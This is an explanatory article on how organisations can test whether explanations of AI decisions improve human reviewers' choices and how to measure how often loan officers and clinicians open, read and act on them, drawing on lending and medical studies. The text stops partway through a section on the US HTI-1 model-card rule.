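# How organisations can get people to open and use explanations of AI decisions

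## What an AI explanation is and who is expected to open it

An AI explanation is information about why an AI system gave a particular result in a particular case. For example, a loan officer at a bank opens a woman's application and sees that an AI system has rated her "high risk", with a link to the reasons below. The officer can click the link, or he can decline the loan without reading them. Lenders, employers and hospitals use similar systems to estimate who will repay, who will do well in a job or who is likely to fall ill. Free software that produces reasons for such estimates has existed since the 2010s, but the people who act on the estimates may not look at the reasons.

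The words "high risk" are the prediction, which is the AI's result and can also be a score or a recommendation. The explanation is behind the link. Separate programs often produce the two. One scores the application, and the other works out afterwards what drove the score. The bank could switch off the second program without changing the scores. A person can therefore use the prediction and skip the explanation, and many people do, as Chan found in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). An explanation like this one, which stays hidden until someone chooses to open it, is an on-demand explanation.

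*Definitions*, part of the guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes a model's output from the decision a person makes after considering that output along with everything else in the file. The output might be a prediction that someone will not default on a loan.

### The forms an explanation takes

The most familiar form is a list of feature contributions. A feature is one item of information that the model takes in, such as income, and its contribution is the number of points by which it raised or lowered an applicant's score. A common way to compute contributions is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the average score, which is the best guess for an applicant about whom the model has no information, and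 the contributions add up to the difference between that average and the applicant's actual score.

Suppose the bank's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, where higher means riskier, and labels anyone above 50 "high risk". The average applicant scores 30. This applicant scores 62, so the explanation has to account for the 32-point difference. This invented model is linear and has four features, each of which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points per unit.

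| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past two years | 3 | 1 | +7 per missed payment | +14 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 45% | 30% | +0.8 per percentage point | +12 |
| Months in current job | 6 | 46 | −0.25 per month | +10 |
| Savings | $9,000 | $5,000 | −1 per $1,000 | −4 |
| Total | | | | +32 |

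Each contribution is the points per unit multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For missed payments, that is 7 × (3 − 1) = 14. The four contributions add up to 32, and 30 + 32 = 62.

Many models are nonlinear, so the effect of one feature can depend on another. For example, a model might add ten points only for people who have missed payments and also started their job recently. SHAP brings in the applicant's features one at a time and records how much the expected score changes at each step. If both traits are rare, whichever comes later is credited with most of the ten points, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order (24 orders for four features).

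The officer may never see these numbers, because the screen often shows only a ranking of the features. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes one-sided rankings, which list only the features that counted towards the decision, from two-sided rankings, which also include those that counted against it. A one-sided ranking would leave out this applicant's savings.

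A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have led to a different result. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have offered it if they earned £45,000. All other facts stay the same, and ideally the change is the smallest that would alter the result. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. The applicant in the table leaves the high-risk band, at exactly 50 points, if her debt payments fall from 45% to 30% of her income. One missed payment instead of three would also get her out, at 48, but she cannot change her payment history, so the counterfactual about debt is more useful to her. Ramon and colleagues point out that the format of an explanation need not follow from the type of model, so the same model can come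 with contributions, counterfactuals or both.

In the United States, lenders give refused applicants reason codes, short standard phrases for the main factors against them. The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), publishes sample letters in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, with phrases such as "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually scored, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bureau considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

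Under the same comment, a lender may choose the reasons in more than one way. It may compare the applicant with all applicants, or only with those who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the choice can change which reasons are listed. If people near the pass mark spend 42% of their income on debt, this applicant, at 45%, loses 2.4 points relative to them instead of 12. Debt might then no longer appear in the letter.

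When the input is a picture, the explanation is usually a heatmap over the regions that mattered most. A system that marks a chest X-ray as probable pneumonia might colour the lower part of the left lung red. LIME, an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe, finds such regions by replacing patches of the image with an average of the neighbouring pixels, running the model again, and estimating from many runs how much each patch mattered. The heatmap shows only the location, so a radiologist still has to work out what in that part of the lung affected the score and whether it was anything medical.

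Language models can produce a written rationale, such as "The applicant has missed three payments in two years and joined her employer six months ago, so the application should be declined." This form of explanation is the easiest to read and probably the hardest to check. If the model has only turned SHAP contributions into prose, a reader can check the prose against those numbers, but if the model also made the recommendation, the rationale is just more of its output and there may be no numbers to check it against.

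Model cards come from the same push for transparency, but they describe a whole model rather than one decision. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- to two-page record of who built the model, which uses it does and does not suit, what data its developers tested it on, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The loan officer could learn from the card that the model is less accurate for applicants under 25, but not why this applicant scored 62. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* similarly distinguishes "process-based" explanations of how an organisation designed and runs its system from "outcome-based" explanations of a particular result.

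### Reviewers and recipients

A reviewer is the employee who sees the AI's result and makes or confirms the decision, such as a loan officer, a recruiter or a clinician. A recipient is the person the decision is about, such as the borrower, the job applicant or the patient. The ICO also counts auditors as an audience, though they oversee the system and do not decide individual cases. Reviewers and recipients differ mainly in timing, because a reviewer can open the explanation before the decision is final, while a recipient usually gets it afterwards, when the remaining options are to accept the decision, dispute it or do better next time.

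The reviewer first uses an explanation to check it against what he knows. Suppose the loan officer clicks the link and sees that the applicant's six months in her job added ten points to her risk score. That gives him a reason, which the label alone would not, to check the payslips in the file. They show that another company bought her employer six months ago and that she has done the same work there for five and a half years. Changing 6 months to 66 moves the contribution from +10 to −5 and lowers the score to 47, which is no longer high risk.

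An AI can draw a doubtful inference from correct data. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes an AI that labels a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. The reviewer learns that the borrower spent those two years earning a professional certificate full-time. This matters only if the gap produced the label, and the reviewer needs the explanation to find out whether it did.

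A reviewer may also want to know what happened to similar people. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), which presents the AI Explainability 360 software toolkit, includes a method that shows a loan officer other customers with similar profiles and repayment records. In *Task 5*, which covers staff training, the ICO also expects reviewers to fit the AI's result to the individual's circumstances and to be able to justify the outcome in terms that person can assess.

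Wachter and colleagues name three aims of explanations for the people who receive them: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result under the current model. The ICO adds that people who know which data went into a decision can challenge it if some of those data were wrong. The form of the explanation affects whether they notice the error. A letter that lists "length of employment" might prompt the applicant to tell the bank about the takeover. A counterfactual about her debts would lead her to pay down a loan, which would help, but the mistake about her job would stay in the file.

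### Opening, reading and using

Opening, reading and using an explanation are three different events. The officer opens it when he clicks the link and the reasons appear. He reads it when he takes in those reasons, which may never happen, since people also click out of habit or to clear a screen. He uses it when it influences what he does next, for instance if he checks the payslips because of it. He can also read an explanation without opening it if the reasons are always displayed beside the score.

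A person can use an explanation without changing the outcome. A loan officer might read that an applicant missed three payments, confirm this in the credit file, and decline the loan as the AI recommended. He has used the explanation as much as a colleague who ends up approving the loan. A recipient of the decision uses the explanation later, for example to correct a record, appeal, or reduce their debt before applying again.

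If the bank's policy is to decline high-risk applicants, the label amounts to a recommendation to decline. Approving the loan anyway is an override, meaning a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. The term is neutral and applies whether the officer approves the loan because of the takeover or because the applicant went to the officer's old school. A reviewer who accepts that a score is accurate might still override it because it depends on something he thinks it shouldn't, such as the applicant's sex.

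Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, such as declining this applicant because of a misleading employment date. Following the AI when it is right is not overreliance, even if the reviewer gave it little thought. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation without checking it therefore overrelies exactly as often as the AI errs. The ICO also warns of the opposite problem, automation-distrust bias, in which people disregard sound results because they distrust the technology. A rise in overrides could mean less overreliance or more distrust, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

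### When the explanation is wrong about the model

An explanation may misdescribe how the model reached its output, whether or not that output is right. The score of 62 could be sound and the reasons listed for it mistaken, or the other way round. The US standards agency, NIST (2021), includes "explanation accuracy" among its four principles for explainable AI, meaning that an explanation should correctly reflect how the system arrived at its output.

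Part of the difficulty is that an explanation, as Lundberg and Lee treat it, is a second, simpler model that approximates the original. Some of the shortcuts that make SHAP practical to compute assume that features vary independently of one another, but in lending they often do not, since people with heavy debts are more likely to miss payments. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that compute contributions and heatmaps, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every method relies on assumptions. The methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. In one comparison that the survey cites, of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between these explanations was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Deliberate tampering can also produce almost any heatmap while barely changing the prediction.

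A written rationale can give the wrong reason for a decision, and this error is harder to notice. A fluent paragraph might cite an applicant's missed payments when her score depended on her postcode. A loan officer who trusts the paragraph will confirm that she missed the payments and decline the loan, without realising that the score was based on where she lives.

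## Checking that the explanation improves decisions

Before an organisation tries to get more people to open an explanation, it should check that reading it improves their decisions. If the explanation makes decisions worse, getting more people to read it does harm. The loan officer who trusted the false paragraph about missed payments might have checked the file more carefully if he had seen only the score. Researchers have run similar checks in medicine, fact-checking and the screening of new ventures, and many of the explanations they tested did not improve decisions.

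### How the test works

Reviewers decide comparable cases, some with no AI, some with the prediction alone, and some with the prediction and the explanation. To score their decisions, the organisation needs cases with known answers, such as old loans that borrowers have repaid or defaulted on. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so for those cases it needs another benchmark, such as the judgement of several senior officers who have not seen the AI's result.

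To measure the effect of the explanation, the organisation has to compare the second condition with the third. Comparing an explained prediction with no AI would measure the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation. In an August 2026 *Nature Medicine* experiment, primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), their accuracy improved by 25.8% when they saw an AI diagnosis alone, and by 17.7% when they also saw an explanation written by a language model. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation may have done no harm, but it did not make the physicians more accurate.

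The organisation should also score cases where the AI is right separately from cases where it is wrong, because an average can hide a loss. Suppose the AI is right on 92% of loans, and the explanation makes officers more likely to agree with it. They wrongly override 2 percentage points fewer of its correct results, but they also catch 10 points fewer of its errors. Overall accuracy rises by about one point (0.92 × 2 − 0.08 × 10 = 1.04). If a missed error costs four times as much as a wrongful override, the explanation still loses the bank money.

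If the AI is wrong in 8% of ordinary cases, a test of a hundred such cases will contain only about eight errors, which is too few to learn much from. The test therefore needs extra cases in which the AI was wrong, and the organisation then has to weight the results to match the real error rate. If half the test cases contain errors, officers may become more suspicious than they are at work, so the test probably overstates how many errors they would catch there.

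### Written explanations can make people check less

The clearest warning comes from a field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 real entries to a competition on global health equity. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

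TECHNIS, a research group that hosted a talk on the experiment in November 2026, summarised the latest results. Recommendations without a rationale brought the evaluators' decisions closer to those of an independent expert panel. Evaluators followed recommendations more when they came with a rationale, but these recommendations did not bring their decisions closer to the panel's. They were especially ready to follow a recommendation to reject, so they turned down more entries that the panel would have advanced.

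The rationale had little effect when GPT-4 failed an entry on an objective criterion, one that evaluators could check against facts. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues found the same pattern in experts and non-experts. Measuring only overall agreement with the AI would have missed this increased deference on subjective criteria. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that overall agreement was roughly 75% with or without the rationale, compared with 54% among people who never saw the recommendation.

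An earlier analysis, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covered 3,002 decisions and found that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. The two analyses therefore differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI. In both, people who saw a rationale decided no better than people who saw only the recommendation.

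The researchers attribute the harm to evaluators reading the rationale instead of checking the entry. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that a fluent rationale can create what the researchers call an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people feel that they understand a decision because someone has given them a convincing reason for it. Mouse-tracking data complicate this account a little. When the AI failed an entry on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more on its recommendation were also more likely to override it, particularly if they had a rationale to examine. The rationale may have helped them find mistakes, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for support.

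In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) observed the loss of checking more directly. They gave 208 online workers an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with the documents behind each verdict one click away. Participants who also received a written explanation used the documents less. They did return to the documents when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, but this is reassuring only if people can see that an explanation is bad, and the false paragraph about missed payments would look sound to them.

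Members of the public also took part in the skin experiment and were easier to sway than the physicians. When the AI was right, a written explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the bare diagnosis did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanation and by 14.6% without it. DHInsights adds that explanations often made them more confident in wrong answers, whereas the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That could be valuable in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can ask a colleague, but a test that scores only the diagnosis would not detect this improvement.

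Some of the evidence that explanations persuade people to accept an AI's errors is weaker than it first appeared. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a written explanation and 37.5% when it gave only an estimate of its confidence. The first version of their paper presented explanations as a trap. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), in a revision of August 2026 the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and the researchers concluded that no single kind works for every task. However, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations from language models made people rely more on the AI, even when it was wrong, without making decisions more accurate.

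Visual explanations have not solved the problem either. In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Seeing a sound AI model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heatmaps were added. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, including one that overpredicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps should have exposed the bias, but most clinicians evidently did not use them that way.

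### Explanations that helped some people

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) had a better result. Physicians diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray, a short case history and written advice. Some of the X-rays also had marks showing where the problem was. The marks improved the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.66%. Radiologists improved by 3.41%, which was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already nearly always right. The marks did appear to help them on the hardest case.

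All the advice in this study was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it more often, including a misleading explanation, would have raised their accuracy. The study is good evidence that marks on an image can stop non-specialists from rejecting a correct diagnosis, but it cannot show whether the same marks would help them notice a wrong one. A hospital that used the study to choose an explanation would still need to test that explanation with incorrect advice.

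Averages can also hide differences between reviewers. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, in three stages matching the test's three conditions. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with the prediction, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation, which compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and practice may account for some of it, since the explanation came last.

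That average includes some clinicians who improved with the explanation and others who got worse. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who improved, but Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work in which such opinions did not predict how much an explanation influenced people. With only ten participants, these findings are tentative, but the variation is a good reason for an organisation to look at each reviewer's results as well as the mean.

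The ultrasound study also shows a way to score reliance when the answer is a number and nearly every answer is slightly off. Clinicians overrelied if they relied on the model when their own estimate was closer to the truth, and underrelied if they did not rely on it when the model's estimate was closer. With explanations, underreliance was about twice as common as overreliance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most of these clinicians would have done better to copy it. More persuasion might have helped here, unlike at MIT Solve.

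### When reviewers depart from the AI

*When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from biographies whether people were teachers or professors. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words such as "research". They reasonably suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

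Lending data from outside the laboratory support this. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve each loan and on what terms, and a loan officer makes the final decision after meeting the applicant online for about 30 minutes. For loans approved in 2024, the researchers compared the actual profit with their calculation of what the AI's recommendations would have earned. The officers' changes raised profit in 52% of cases, but on average they lowered it by about 0.5% of the amount lent.

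Officers added more value when they drew on information that is hard to put into a model, such as the story behind a lawsuit or whether the borrower's family would help. They added less when applications were complex or when they had a personal connection to the borrower. The company did not vary what officers saw of the AI's reasons, so the data measure the value of officers' changes to the AI's recommendations, not the value of explanations. They do suggest that an explanation in lending would need to help officers recognise when they know something the model does not, like the officer who found the takeover in the payslips.

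### The net value of one opening

An organisation can combine its test results with its own costs to estimate what one opening is worth. Each time a reviewer opens an explanation, the AI's result is either wrong or right. If it is wrong, the explanation may lead the reviewer to catch the error and avoid a loss. If it is right, the explanation may lead the reviewer to override it by mistake. Reading takes time in both cases. On average, then:

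**Net value = (AI error rate × share of errors caught × loss avoided) − (share of correct results × share wrongly overridden × cost) − reading time**

The share of errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct predictions that they wrongly override are both measured as changes from what reviewers do with the prediction alone. If officers catch 25% of errors with the score alone and 65% with the explanation, the explanation has raised the share caught by 40 percentage points.

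In an invented example, a bank's AI is wrong in 8% of cases. The explanation leads officers to catch 40% of those errors, saving $2,000 each time. It also leads them to wrongly override 2% of correct results, at a cost of $500 each. Reading an explanation costs $1.50 in officer time.

- Errors caught: 0.08 × 0.40 × $2,000 = $64.00
- Wrongful overrides: 0.92 × 0.02 × $500 = $9.20
- Net value: $64.00 − $9.20 − $1.50 = **$53.30**

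The table gives the point at which each figure would make the net value negative if the others stayed the same.

| Figure | In the example | Net value turns negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 8% | below 1.4% |
| Share of errors caught | 40% | below 6.7% |
| Loss avoided per error caught | $2,000 | below $334 |
| Share of correct results wrongly overridden | 2% | above 13.6% |
| Cost of a wrongful override | $500 | above $3,397 |
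| Reading time | $1.50 | above $54.80 |

Reading time hardly matters to this bank, but it may matter a great deal to an officer who spends the time and gets none of the $2,000. The margins shrink when several figures are worse at once. With an error rate of 3% and a catch rate of 15%, the bank loses $2.20 each time an officer opens the explanation, though neither change alone would cause a loss.

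An explanation can also reduce the share of errors caught, by persuading people to accept wrong results. In the earlier example, the explanation lowered the share of errors that officers caught by 10 percentage points and the share of correct results they wrongly overrode by 2 points. The missed errors cost $16.00 per opening, the avoided overrides save $9.20, and the reading time costs $1.50, for a net loss of $8.30. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a year and raises its opening rate from 10% to 60%, it gains about $266,500 from the 5,000 extra openings with the first explanation, but loses $41,500 with this one.

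If the AI were wrong in only 4% of cases, the same persuasive explanation would come out 10 cents ahead. Persuading officers to follow the AI can help when it is accurate enough, because there are few errors for them to miss and many correct results they might otherwise overrule. But a bank in that position could probably get the same benefit more cheaply by telling officers how accurate the AI is.

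Errors also differ in cost, so a single average can be misleading. Suppose half of the bank's AI errors are wrong refusals that cost $500 in lost profit, and half are wrong approvals that cost $3,500. The average is still $2,000. If the explanation helps officers catch 60% of the wrong refusals but only 20% of the wrong approvals, the average catch rate is still 40%, but the errors caught are worth $40 per opening instead of $64. The net value falls to $29.30. The MIT Solve experiment is a reason to do this calculation separately for each kind of error, because the harm from the rationales there came from wrong rejections.

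### When to fix the explanation and when to withdraw it

An organisation should encourage people to open an explanation only if the net value stays positive under pessimistic assumptions, such as the lowest catch rate consistent with its test results. If it does not, what the organisation should do instead depends on how the explanation fails.

Some explanations add nothing because they take too much effort to use, and these are worth fixing. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking the AI's explanation was as hard as doing the reading task without it, and people accepted the AI's answer. The researcher Vasconcelos says people are more likely to think about an explanation that is simpler than the task. The loan officer could get a short list of contributions, with a link from "6 months in current job" to the payslips.

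An explanation that leads reviewers to miss errors needs a different fix, because clearer prose could make it even more persuasive. The organisation can replace the prose with the evidence behind the result, or give reasons for and against the result, which Okoone lists among the MIT Solve researchers' suggestions. It can also explain why the AI's answer differs from the one a person would probably have given. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) supports that approach. The organisation can also use cognitive forcing, an on-screen step that makes reviewers think before they can accept the result.

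After any repair, the organisation should run the test again. If the net value is still negative, it should remove the explanation from the reviewers' screen and keep showing the prediction. It should do this immediately, without waiting for a repair, if the explanation leads reviewers to miss errors that nobody will catch later, such as a wrong all-clear on a scan or the wrong refusal of an applicant who is unlikely to appeal. The organisation may still owe the recipient reasons for the decision, so it should keep a record of the explanation even when reviewers no longer see it.

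## Measuring how often explanations are opened and used

Once an organisation knows that an explanation improves decisions, it needs to find out how often reviewers look at it. Software can record whether a reviewer opened the explanation, whether they did so before deciding, how long it stayed on the screen, and whether the decision then changed. None of these measures can establish that the reviewer read the explanation, and staff who know that a manager is watching the figures can raise them without reading any more than before.

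### The opening rate

The opening rate is the share of decisions in which the reviewer opened the explanation before deciding. Suppose the bank's AI scores 1,000 applications in a month and the log contains 350 openings. Dividing 350 by 1,000 gives 35%, but both numbers need correcting.

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Applications scored | 1,000 |
| Software approved the loan without an officer | −200 |
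| Explanation failed to load | −100 |
| **Decisions in which an officer could open the explanation** | **700** |
| Openings in the log | 350 |
| Repeat openings of the same explanation | −60 |
| Openings by trainers, auditors and IT staff | −40 |
| Openings after the decision | −50 |
| **Decisions with an opening beforehand** | **200** |

The opening rate is 200 out of 700, or 29%.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the measured rate of opening. Nestor, Fedotov and colleagues (2021), in *An electronic health record (EHR) log analysis shows limited clinician engagement*, studied a New York hospital where researchers had put genetic test results into the medical records of 1,071 volunteers. The patients' clinicians had not asked for the tests. Over about 14 months, clinicians opened the results of 13 patients, or 1%. However, only 30 clinicians reached the genetics section of one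 of these records, and 13 of those 30 (43%) opened a result. The 1% figure is probably low because few clinicians came across the results, since those who did were fairly willing to look. If so, the hospital would gain more from telling clinicians that a result exists than from rewriting it.

The 1% also combines positive and negative results, which differ greatly in importance. Clinicians opened 5 of the 50 positive results (10%) and 8 of the 1,021 negative ones (0.8%). A bank could similarly calculate separate rates for high-risk and low-risk applicants.

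The log contained 179 visits to the volunteers' genetics sections, but Nestor and colleagues first had to remove 145 made by the research team, IT staff and other people who were not treating patients. Including them would have made the number of visits look five times as high.

Even an accurate opening rate does not show whether people read the explanations they opened, and it is the easiest measure to inflate. An officer who opens every explanation and immediately closes it has an opening rate of 100%. The rate is also meaningless if explanations are always on the screen, because there is nothing to open.

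### Opening before the decision

The order of events matters because an explanation cannot influence a decision that someone has already made. An officer who declines an applicant and then opens the explanation to copy the reasons into a letter is using it legitimately, but it did not help him decide. The bank should count these openings separately.

The software usually records a decision when the officer submits it, which may be some time after he made up his mind. He might see "high risk", select "decline", open the explanation because the bank expects it, and submit two seconds later. The log would show that he opened the explanation before deciding. Recording when he first selects an option, as well as when he submits it, would catch this case, but not one in which he decides before touching the screen. Officers can also inflate the measure by routinely opening the explanation first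 and ignoring it.

### Time on the page

The time people spend on an explanation helps to show whether they read it. In the genetics study, the groups of clinicians who mostly opened a result spent 93 or 151 seconds on average, while the groups who mostly went no further than the genetics section spent between 3 and 17 seconds. The researchers measured time until the next action in the log, so if a doctor answered the phone with a result on the screen, the call would count as reading time.

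Median viewing time is a better figure to report than the average, which can also be distorted by one long phone call taken while a screen is open. Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, followed 799 alerts about the medicines of older patients who had just left hospital. The alerts went to the inboxes of 75 primary care physicians in Massachusetts in 2010 and 2011. When physicians did not go straight on to the patient's record, they kept the alert on the screen for an average of 26 seconds and a median of 15.

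A reviewer who opens an explanation only briefly may still have read it. An experienced loan officer can take in "6 months in current job" in two seconds and then check the payslips, while a new colleague may spend a minute on the same explanation and learn nothing from it. A minimum reading time would penalise the experienced officer, and the new colleague could meet it by leaving the window open.

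Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring reading. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 19 intensive-care physicians treat a mannequin in a hospital simulation room. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, some safe and some dangerous, with four kinds of explanation on the same screen, and could revise their doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded each fixation, a moment when the eyes rest on one spot.

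The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 times on average) than when it was safe (704 times). Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study had too few participants (19) to confirm or rule out a difference. The physicians also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI material as when looking at the patient, the chart or the monitor, which suggests that they were concentrating less on the AI material.

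The physicians seem to have noticed that something was wrong without turning to the explanations to find out what. They may have been right not to, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They might have paid more attention to an explanation that fitted the bad advice.

The same experiment suggests that organisations can't rely on simply asking staff whether they use explanations. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each kind did not match how much they had looked at it. Asking is still common. *State-of-the-art Dashboards on Clinical Indicator Data to Support Reflection on Practice* (Bucalon, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 dashboards that show clinicians data about their own work. Researchers had questioned clinicians about 11 of them, and had used clinical indicators and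 usage logs to evaluate 14. Half of the studies did not state how long the evaluation lasted, which is a serious omission in a study of use because staff may open a new dashboard every day for a week and then forget about it.

Only one of these healthcare studies, the eye-tracking experiment, is about AI explanations. The others are about genetic results, medication alerts and performance data. Their methods are useful, but their results are not good evidence that a hospital's opening rate for AI explanations would be 1%.

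### What the reviewer does next

The most direct sign that reviewers use an explanation is that they act differently after opening it. To detect this, the software must first record what the reviewer intends to do. The bank could show the officer the score, ask for a provisional decision, and only then offer the explanation. Nagendran and colleagues recorded physicians' doses before and after showing them the recommendation and explanations together, so either could have caused a change in dose.

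This measure misses every case in which the explanation confirms the decision. Officers can also inflate it by entering "approve" as a provisional decision when they intend to decline. A changed decision can be worse than the original, so the bank has to check changed decisions against known answers. For instance, managers can mix planted cases, which are test cases with a known AI error, into normal work.

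An organisation can learn little about its explanations from counting changed decisions unless it also logs how often people open the explanations. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the AI in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians had reviewed them. The reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. They were plainly not just accepting its output, but these figures do not show whether its reasons helped them.

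The bank can also log smaller actions, such as whether the officer opens the payslips after reading about the applicant's job. Amroze and colleagues did this with their alerts and found that physicians viewed the patient's record within five minutes after 208 of the 616 alerts that could be tracked this way, or 34%. Across all 799 alerts, the share was 67% by the end of the next day. The longer period includes physicians who read the alert between appointments and came back to it later, but also some who opened the record for an unrelated reason. The bank should choose its time limit before it looks at the results, or it will be tempted to choose the one that makes the results look better.

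Someone opened each of those 799 alerts, and the physician to whom the alert was addressed opened 78% of them. But the trial that used the alerts found no increase in follow-up visits and no fall in hospital readmissions. A high opening rate therefore doesn't show that the information improves decisions, which has to be tested separately.

### Why comparing openers with non-openers misleads

Officers choose when to open an explanation, and they probably do so more often when a case is difficult. It is therefore misleading to use the bank's log to compare decisions in which they opened the explanation with decisions in which they did not.

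Suppose the explanation has no effect. Half of the bank's 1,000 cases are easy and half are hard. Officers get 96% of the easy cases right and 76% of the hard ones. They open the explanation in 10% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 50 | 250 | 238 of 300 | 79% |
| Not opened | 450 | 250 | 622 of 700 | 89% |

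The explanation appears to lower accuracy by about ten points, although it did nothing.

Differences between officers can produce the opposite error. If careful officers open more explanations and would have made better decisions anyway, the explanations will seem more helpful than they are. In the genetics study, everyone who opened a result practised internal medicine, and none of the 11 surgeons, anaesthetists and other specialists opened one. Any comparison of the two groups' patients would mostly have measured the difference between the doctors' jobs. The bank can adjust for a case's difficulty and the officer's experience, but not for doubts the officer never recorded. The clicks in the MIT Solve experiment were hard to interpret for the same reason.

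The bank can solve this by randomly choosing which cases come with an explanation, then comparing all the cases in each group, including those in which the officer didn't open the explanation.

Random assignment can also show what makes people open something. In *Attention Discrimination* (2016), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues sent job applications with randomly varied names to employers in the Czech Republic and Germany, and tracked how much effort the employers put into inspecting the CVs. Because the names were random, they must have caused any systematic difference in effort. Employers put less effort into inspecting the CVs of applicants whose names suggested a negatively stereotyped minority. Landlords in the same study looked up more information about minority applicants.

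The researchers argue that people focus their attention where it might change their decision. An employer choosing a few candidates from many concentrates on those who already look promising, whereas a landlord who would accept most tenants looks for reasons to refuse. The employers were reading CVs rather than AI explanations, but a loan officer might behave like them and skip the explanations for applicants he already expects to decline. The bank should therefore compare opening rates across groups of applicants as well as across risk scores. If officers open fewer explanations for one ethnic group, they will probably miss more of the errors in that group's files, and the overall opening rate would not show this.

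### The American model cards that nobody could show were read

A dispute in US hospital regulation shows what can happen when nobody has usage data. It concerned model cards, which describe a whole model and do not explain individual results, but the central question was whether anyone had opened them.

In December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced HTI-1, a rule for federally certified health-record software. HHS (2023) said such software supported care in more than 96% of US hospitals. From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of that tool. According to Nonalgorithmic, these covered who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, its known risks and how well it performed.

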